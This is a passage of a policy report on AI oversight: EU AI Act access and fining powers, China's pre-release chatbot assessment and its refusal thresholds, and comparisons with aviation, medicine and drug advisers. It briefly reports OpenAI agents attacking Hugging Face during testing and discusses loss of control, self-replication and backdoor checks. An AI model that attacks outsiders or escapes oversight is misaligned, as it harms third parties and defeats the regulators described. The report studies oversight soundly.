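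Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, ignores a demand for changes or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Higher figures in the press, of up to 7%, refer to other parts of the Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

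The Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems and added some bans, but did not change these powers. The Commission's edition of the Act marks every passage the Omnibus changed, and Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 have no such marks.

### How deep the access can go

Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under this regulation the Commission can demand access to:

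- the model's weights and source code;
- the computers that host the model;
- the state of the system while it runs, which testers may inspect and change;
- anything that the company's own employees can see.

On paper, this access is at least as deep as the highest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed, and deeper than any AISI is known to have had. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, which matters because a slow connection limits the number of runs.

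The company may also have to switch off any logging of the testers' activity where necessary to protect the evaluation. Testers could then keep their questions secret from the company even when they work on its systems.

The list does not mention versions of a model without safeguards. However, companies must ensure that no technical constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission could reasonably argue that a model's refusal to answer is such a constraint when the test is meant to measure a dangerous ability.

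The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward in the case of METR, which now works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI. The Commission has already hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators recognise signs that a model might escape human control, according to The Irish Times (2026). The rule does not ban ties to AI companies outright, which is probably wise given how few groups can do this work.

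The regulation also gives the Commission something close to a power to stop a release. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the company must appear at first sight to have broken the Act. The second condition could be hard to meet if a company has followed every rule and still built a dangerous model.

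Fines take longer. A company has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and the Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. These rules don't require the Commission to publish evaluation results, and the regulation protects business secrets, so the public could learn less from a compulsory European test than from a voluntary British one.

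### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act also created a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which advises the Office on how to evaluate models and which ones pose a systemic risk. The European Commission appoints the experts for renewable terms of 24 months. Most of them work in universities, and their chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the members must support it. That means 31 of the 60, so missing the vote has the same effect as voting no.

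After an alert, the Commission "may" request documents, evaluate the model and demand changes, but it does not have to, and Article 90 does not require it to explain a decision to do nothing. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without an alert, because Article 92 mentions alerts only as an example of when it might do so.

The panel's advice has more legal weight than AISI's, which gives no British official any power over a developer. If the panel suspects that a model is dangerous, it can send a formal alert to the AI Office, which can demand the model's weights. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company on its behalf.

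AISI has an advantage over the panel because it has models to test and its own staff to test them. The panel's members have other jobs and depend largely on the Commission or the companies for information about unreleased models. They may suspect a danger without being able to demonstrate it, although Article 90 requires only "reason to suspect".

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, does not mention any alert.

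Others can also prompt the Office to act. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about that model's developer (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Employees can report their employers through a confidential whistleblower tool.

### The code of practice and outside evaluators

The Act requires companies to test their most advanced models but gives little detail on how. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill that gap, and the EU published it in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

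The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for qualified independent evaluators to test a signatory's model in addition to the company's own tests. A company is exempt if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find one, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

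Signatories also promise that after releasing a model, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This commitment is more specific than anything in the published American agreements. But companies choose the evaluators themselves, and words like "adequate" give them wide discretion.

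Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing can also help a company facing a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

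### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's law firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the Office, so he is more likely to have seen the letters.

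One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The other set concerned safety and security, including independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients or said how many companies received this second set. Some news reports say all 30 or so requests were about safety, apparently confusing the two sets.

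Mätzler writes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is a little misleading because companies have to answer them. Under Article 91, the company "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it fails to comply. Companies don't have to answer a simple request about certain AI systems that the Office also supervises, according to Mondaq, but the rules for models contain no such exception.

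The first hard case concerns the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's testing incidents, both disclosed in July. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August requests or came later.

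If that report is right, the Office rejected a company's voluntary account and legally required a better one, which AISI cannot do. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says the rules have already forced companies to hand over information, but he declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the answers contained anything new.

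No Article 92 evaluation, demand for changes or fine appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the regulator is reluctant to act, because four months is a short time when it has to read dozens of replies first. Nobody therefore knows how a company would react to a demand for its weights.

### Models in testing and models not sold in Europe

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Article 2 of the Act supports their argument, since it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both companies' models were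 being tested when they attacked outsiders.

Regnier rejects this reading and says the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. A related argument is that the duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including early training, so a company that intends to sell a model in Europe would have to manage the risks well before the sale.

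The Commission's argument seems stronger for a model that later goes on sale, because a company that ignored the risks during testing can hardly have managed them over the model's whole life. The members of parliament have the better case when a company uses a model only for its own research. Such a model may be more capable than anything on the market and, as the Hugging Face attack showed, can still harm outsiders. No court has settled the question, and the answer will matter more as companies use their best models internally for longer.

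A company can also keep its model out of Europe. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, a commentator named Farrell argues that the Office has a legal basis to seek some oversight of Anthropic's Mythos if the company plans to offer it in the EU. If it does not, the Office's strongest threat, removal from the European market, has little force. This is probably why Mythos 5.1 was out of the Office's reach, since Anthropic at first offered it only to approved American organisations. Most companies will eventually want European customers, but by the time they seek them, people elsewhere may have been using the model for months.

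The Commission must also wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay matters less for frontier safety, because the most capable models now in use were released after August 2025.

### The wait for Mythos

Almost a month after AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview, the Commission was still negotiating for access to the model. According to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*, Regnier said on 11 May that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without discussing access in concrete terms, while OpenAI had offered access to its new model unprompted. OpenAI gave the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber that month.

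European access to Mythos needed approval from the US government as well as Anthropic, and the US government at first opposed sharing the model with governments abroad, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. By 1 June the Commission was describing its talks with Anthropic as productive, and CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get access. The American export order followed on 12 June.

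ENISA obtained Mythos 5 in September and began testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got access three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

The EU's wait for access was not a real test of Article 92, though it looks bad for the EU's approach because Britain got a comparable model much sooner without any legal power. For most of the wait, the Commission could not yet enforce the Act, and ENISA, which is not part of the AI Office, got its access through negotiation. There is no public sign that the AI Office itself has tested a Mythos model or demanded one.

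The episode exposes a problem that Article 92 may not solve. If the US government forbids a company to share a model with foreigners and the Commission demands access to it, the company has to disobey one of them. Article 101 makes no exception for this situation, though the Commission would still have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and any fine would have to be proportionate. A company might well decide that a European fine is the lesser risk. An EU official, speaking anonymously to AFP, admitted that trouble with access could arise again.

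### Staff and political will

The Office has around 125 staff, slightly more than AISI, but they also handle copyright, training summaries and much else besides testing. In July the Commission announced 38 additional people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It is unclear whether the figure of 125 includes them. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist and member of the scientific panel, as its lead scientific adviser.

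Benifei thinks the Office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks it faces. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says it needs "far more people and technical expertise". The access rules add to the problem, because an office that demands weights and source code needs people who can use them. Farrell's recommendation to combine British technical expertise with the EU's legal power is a sensible goal, but the EU would face the same hiring problem as Britain and the United States.

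The Office also depends on political backing. It is part of the Commission, which handles the EU's trade relations with Washington, and most of the companies the Office supervises are American. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Partly for this reason, Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the Office's operational independence. The American testing centre's experience in 2026 suggests he is right to worry about placing a technical body inside a political one, although the Office at least has its powers written into law.

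Before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The Office has so few staff that concentrating on those companies is probably the only way it could carry out a serious evaluation soon.

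## China's required assessment before public release

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can keep a chatbot off the mainland market until officials are satisfied with how it behaves. A Chinese company must pass the CAC's assessment before release, whereas the EU's AI Office mostly supervises models already on sale. The CAC mainly assesses the content of a model's answers, and its published test has no questions specifically about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control.

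### Which services need approval

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the main rules in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. Article 17, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". An earlier draft would have required an assessment of every generative AI service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

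The narrower wording still covers typical chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise. In 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. Some industry insiders said officials had even included products meant only for businesses.

Foreign companies also need approval. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to offer Apple Intelligence on tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

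An app that only calls a model already approved by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) goes through a lighter process, called registration, with the local cyberspace office. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 full filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Full filings totalled 346 in March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The 2026 figures count services and apps, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) notes.

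Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without an assessment. The measures also do not mention publishing a model's weights, although several leading Chinese models have public weights. A company that runs a chatbot in China has to file it, but it is unclear whether a company that only posts weights for download has to do the same.

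### A filing that works like a licence

The Chinese word for the procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. Under a 2022 rule for recommendation algorithms, companies had to file within 10 working days after launching a service, so the filing was clearly not a request for permission. The 2023 measures refer to the same filing system, and scholars have disagreed about whether filing under them became a form of licensing.

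Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators treated the process as licensing, because they did not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan. The lawyers described a second, much harder procedure for generative AI that had developed alongside the old one, in which officials tested models before launch and sent companies back to retrain them.

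An undated guide from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes a similar process:

1. The company reports to the provincial cyberspace office and gets a filing form.
2. It tests its own model and prepares the documents and test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes the documents or the model and applies again.
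4. The national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. If the service passes, it gets a filing number. If not, the company has to file again.

A company can keep trying, so the government's power is more like a power to delay a release than a final veto. But a delay with no fixed end can do as much damage as a refusal. Nobody outside the government knows how often companies are delayed or refused, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the process. Bit Wise notes that the rest had not necessarily failed, because academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have applied.

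The procedure has probably changed since those interviews. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and might reserve the thorough review for high-risk models. In August 2024 the CAC's head promised to streamline the process. The CAC approved 133 services in September and October 2026, or about two a day. At that rate, most of them seem unlikely to get anything like the weeks of expert testing that AISI gives a single frontier model.

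After launch, the regulator can also order corrections under the 2023 measures, and it can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Other laws provide further penalties. App stores help to enforce the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. It said they lacked licences required under existing rules, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023).

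### What officials receive

Under the Guangzhou guide, a company submits a safety assessment report, its user agreement, its privacy policy and the rules its staff follow when labeling training data. It also describes its algorithm, training data and content moderation, and provides its list of blocked keywords and test questions.

Officials get two kinds of test account, one with the company's added moderation filters and one without, so they can tell whether the model itself refused a request or the filters blocked it.

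An account without moderation still gives access to a model that the company has trained to refuse certain requests. The guide does not ask for a helpful-only version, which would lack this training, or for the model's weights.

Officials may be able to demand more during an inspection. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms and to give "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". That wording might be broad enough to cover a helpful-only model, though it does not mention one. Article 19 also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

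### The test and its numbers

The most detailed public description of the test is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Most of the standard's numbers come from a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

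The standard lists 31 safety risks. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them, and updates the questions at least once a month. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer.

Testers then draw random samples. The last column of this table shows the results for an imaginary chatbot.

| What testers measure | Minimum sample | Required result | Imaginary chatbot |
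|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with none of the 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 932 (93.2%): pass |
| Answers with none of the 31 risks, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 941 (94.1%): pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 288 (96%): pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | No more than 5% | 21 (7%): fail |

The chatbot fails this part of the assessment because it refuses too many questions it should answer, and a model has to meet every requirement. Those questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A model that has learned to refuse questions on subjects such as separatism and ethnic hatred may also refuse these harmless ones. To pass, the company has to cut the 21 wrong refusals to 15 or fewer without letting the 288 correct ones fall below 285.

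The company could also pass by chance. If the chatbot's true rate of wrong refusals is 7%, it has roughly a 10% chance of passing this part on each fresh random sample of 300 questions, so a company that repeats the test often enough will eventually pass without improving the model. The government's own tests should make this harder.

The test questions have a similar weakness. The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. It does not clearly require them to keep the questions used for training out of the final test, so a model could do well because it was trained on them.

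The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". People check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply these numbers. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the test methods are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The 2024 document let companies report that they met only some of the requirements if they explained why. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies. The government has also not published what its own testers ask.

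### Forbidden content and dangerous abilities

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, the promotion of terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination.
- Five concern commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven concern the rights of other people, such as privacy and health.
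- Two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

Companies must write at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. At least 850 questions therefore concern core values or discrimination. The minimums add up to 1,130, so a company with a bank of 2,000 questions can divide the other 870 among the 31 risks as it likes.

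The 31 risks don't explicitly include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Some dangerous answers would probably still count as failures. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent could fall under endangering national security or other people's health. But a model passes such a question by refusing to answer, even if it is capable of answering. The test doesn't measure how well a model can hack a network or whether it stays within its task when it works as an agent.

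The 90% threshold would also be too low for these dangers. It allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, especially when the questions are designed to provoke them, but it would not be for working instructions for a biological weapon.

The 2024 document did mention such risks in one sentence, which told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice. The 2025 standard omits the sentence, but this is weak evidence that the government lost interest, because the standard omits the whole chapter of general provisions that contained it.

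The 2025 standard added a requirement to check models regularly for backdoors. This is the closest it comes to testing for hidden behaviour, but assessors only have to confirm that the company has a method and has kept records of using it. Other additions extend the rules to more products, and one new section covers models that run on a user's own device. The 133 services approved in September and October 2026 included three for phones and one that imitates human interaction.

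The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies released in September 2025, goes further than the required test by discussing loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is not binding, and it does not set a test that a model must pass before release.

The CAC's priorities are understandable, since its main job is to police online content. All the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be central to the government's own tests too.

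### Researchers who test for frontier risks

In China, as in Britain, some of the public work on frontier risks comes from bodies that cannot stop a release. The best example is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. The paper tested models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and set a "yellow line" for each as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now well behind the frontier, so the results are weak evidence of current dangers, but they show that Chinese researchers can run the kind of test that is missing from the national standard.

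The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, warns in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that AI safety is becoming harder to test and that traditional management methods are poorly suited to it. The report offers companies an advisory framework for managing the risks, which they do not have to follow to release a model.

These researchers can help write the standards for China's compulsory assessment, a route to influence that AISI lacks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped draft the 2024 document, alongside universities, government institutes and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek joined the drafters of the 2025 standard. Companies therefore help write the test their own products must pass, which probably makes it more practical but gives them a chance to resist costly additions. So far, the researchers' involvement has not produced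 a required test for dangerous abilities.

China could introduce such a test more easily than Britain or the United States, because companies there already have to submit their services before launch. The standards committee could add questions about weapons or cyberattacks without a new law. A serious evaluation would be harder, since testers would need helpful-only models, practice networks and far more time per service than the rate of two approvals a day suggests they spend now.

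The CAC's results are also less useful to outsiders than the advisory bodies' results. Its public list shows that DeepSeek's chatbot passed, but not how it scored or what testers found. Most public government information about DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber abilities comes from AISI and its American counterpart, which tested the model's public weights.

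## Advisory bodies and regulators in aviation, medicines and drug policy

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart can recommend changes to a model but cannot order them. Some older public bodies have worked under the same limit for decades, so there is a record of how often others follow their advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, committees of outside experts vote on medicines for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises ministers on which drugs to ban.

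### Crash investigations

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with serious accidents on roads, railways, ships and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot write safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, writes the rules for aircraft.

Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena witnesses and documents from anywhere in the country and sue in federal court if someone refuses. Its investigators can also enter property where an accident happened or where the wreckage lies.

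Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department in 1974, reasoning that an investigator had to be fully independent of the agencies it might criticise. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The U.S. Code provides for their removal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This protection may be weaker in practice, since President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

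Under section 1135 of the same title, the transportation secretary must reply in writing to each of the board's recommendations within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The secretary must include a timetable for any acceptance and reasons for any refusal, and the board posts the replies online. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 procedures for handling the board's advice. Its agencies must now answer urgent recommendations within 30 days, meet the board at least quarterly, and tell the department's leadership about any impasse, including one over cost.

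Private companies do not have this duty. The board asks them to reply within the same 90 days, but the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* states that the board "can only make recommendations and advocate".

According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed since 1967. That is a high rate for a body that cannot give orders, but it excludes open recommendations, and a regulator can resist one for years before the board closes it. The board itself also decides whether a response is good enough.

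The board's recent record with the FAA is worse. In 2025 it closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and six as unacceptable. At the end of the year another 60 were still open with responses the board considered unacceptable. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's finding that the railway regulator had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations. These counts are compatible with the 82% figure, which covers nearly six decades and every kind of recipient, including manufacturers and local transport operators.

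Many recipients act before the board makes a formal recommendation. The board counted 356 such actions in 2025, compared with 131 new recommendations. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit on the approach to its end-of-line stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour. Repairing the flaws that AISI reports is similarly inexpensive for AI companies.

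### Advice the FAA did not take

In 2019 the board asked the FAA to bring all sightseeing flights in powered aircraft under one set of national standards. Some of these flights operate under an exception to the FAA's rules for commuter and on-demand flights, and the board thought the FAA's oversight was too weak to protect their paying passengers. The FAA was required to reply, and said publicly that its existing approach was in the best interest of safety. It also pointed to a 2024 rule that requires air tour operators to have a system for managing safety risks. The board answered that such a system was no substitute for common standards. In 2025, when the FAA had still not adopted common standards, the board recorded the recommendation as closed with unacceptable action.

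The board has had more success, though slowly, with ADS-B. Aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast their position, and those with ADS-B In can receive these broadcasts and warn their pilots. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in certain airspace since January 2020, but not ADS-B In. Senator Ted Cruz says the board has called repeatedly over two decades for aircraft to have both, according to AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act*.

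On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations* reports that simulations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) indicated ADS-B In with an alert function would have warned the crews up to 59 seconds before impact.

In March 2025, after the crash, the board warned that helicopters on one route flew too close to aircraft using one of the runways, and the transportation secretary acted at once. The board also advised equipping the country's aircraft with ADS-B In, but this costs much more, so the debate moved to Congress. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025 that would require the equipment by the end of 2031. In the House, some members objected to the cost, and the chairman of the transport committee wanted to exempt private aircraft.

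The House then produced its own bill, which the board publicly criticised as too weak. The committee approved a revised version by 62 votes to 0, and the board said the new wording properly addressed its recommendations, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*. The board had no vote, but its objection probably helped to change the text. The pilots' union still thought the bill too weak for commercial aircraft.

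In November 2026, the two chambers reached a deal on ADS-B In but were still negotiating over military aircraft, Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. Senator Jerry Moran said the debate could run into 2027, according to Daleo (2026) in *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*. The board had subpoena powers and had published evidence, but almost two years after the crash that killed 67 people, it had not secured the requirement.

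### Votes on medicines

A company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new medicine in the United States. The agency may first ask an advisory committee to vote on a question such as whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, but the vote is not binding. Committees must normally meet in public, and their meetings sometimes reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential.

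Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which committees voted. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time (about 83 cases). It was more restrictive than its advisers in three-quarters of those cases and less restrictive in the rest. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided, but had no measurable association with media coverage or committee members' conflicts of interest.

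A later study seems to contradict the finding that the FDA is usually stricter than its advisory committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes that could be assessed, or 88%. But when the FDA and a committee disagreed, the FDA had more often approved a drug that the committee opposed.

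The difference comes largely from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and colleagues followed each decision for one year, while Daval and colleagues also checked what had happened by November 2022. Their results for new drugs show how the picture changes:

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approved after a vote in favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
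| FDA had not approved after a vote against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

The one-year figure of 73% is close to the 75% that Zhang and colleagues found. Over a longer period, the FDA approved many drugs that had lost a vote, after a median wait of 700 days, compared with 74 days for drugs that had won one. New evidence may have justified many of these approvals, so the FDA was not always overruling its advisers, but it seldom asked the committee to review that evidence.

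At one year, committees had supported 69% of the new drugs and the FDA had approved 63%. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 55% of the time by chance (0.69 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.37). They matched 86% of the time, so they are clearly connected, but this does not prove that the votes caused the decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may be predicting what the FDA was already going to do, or that the agency may set up a committee in a way that favours the answer it wants.

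The FDA also usually decides whether to consult a committee. It held 50 advisory committee meetings on drugs in 2012 but 18 in 2021. Among new drugs that the FDA went on to approve, the share that had gone before a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA's rate of agreement with its committees stayed high throughout. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports 85% agreement across 88 meetings in those years. A regulator can therefore follow an adviser's recommendations at a steady rate while the adviser loses influence because it is consulted less often.

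The best-known disagreement came in 2021, when the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisory committee voted almost unanimously against it. Three committee members resigned. The committee could not stop the approval, but because it had met in public, people could see that the FDA had rejected its own experts' advice.

### Cannabis and the dismissal of David Nutt

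Britain's drug advisers have a stronger right to be consulted than the FDA's advisory committees, which officials can usually skip. The *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and required it to keep drug misuse under review. The Act puts banned drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for A. Under section 2, a minister who wants to add, remove or reclassify a drug must consult the council before putting the order to Parliament. The section does not require the minister to follow the council's advice or to explain rejecting it.

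In 2004 the government moved cannabis from Class B to Class C. The council reviewed the evidence again in 2008 and recommended keeping cannabis in Class C. Jacqui Smith, then home secretary, moved it back to Class B anyway from January 2009, which raised the maximum sentence for possession from two years to five.

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who chaired the council, criticised the decision in a lecture published in October 2009 as a pamphlet, *Estimating Drug Harms*. He argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. On 30 October Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt, saying he could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other council members resigned within two weeks.

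Johnson had a point, because the right penalty for a drug depends on values as well as on measurements of harm, and voters can remove a minister but not a scientist. But Nutt was defending advice that the council had already given and published. If a chair can be dismissed for that, future chairs have good reason to keep quiet when a minister ignores their advice.

In 2010 the government adopted principles that protect advisers' freedom to speak and under which ministers should explain publicly why they reject scientific advice. The principles are not law, and ministers can still reject the advice. The government does follow the council's advice in some cases, especially when the council recommends a ban. In spring 2010 the council advised the government to control the stimulant mephedrone, and the ban took effect within weeks. In 2023 it advised against bringing nitrous oxide, or laughing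 gas, under the 1971 Act, but the government made the gas a Class C drug that November.

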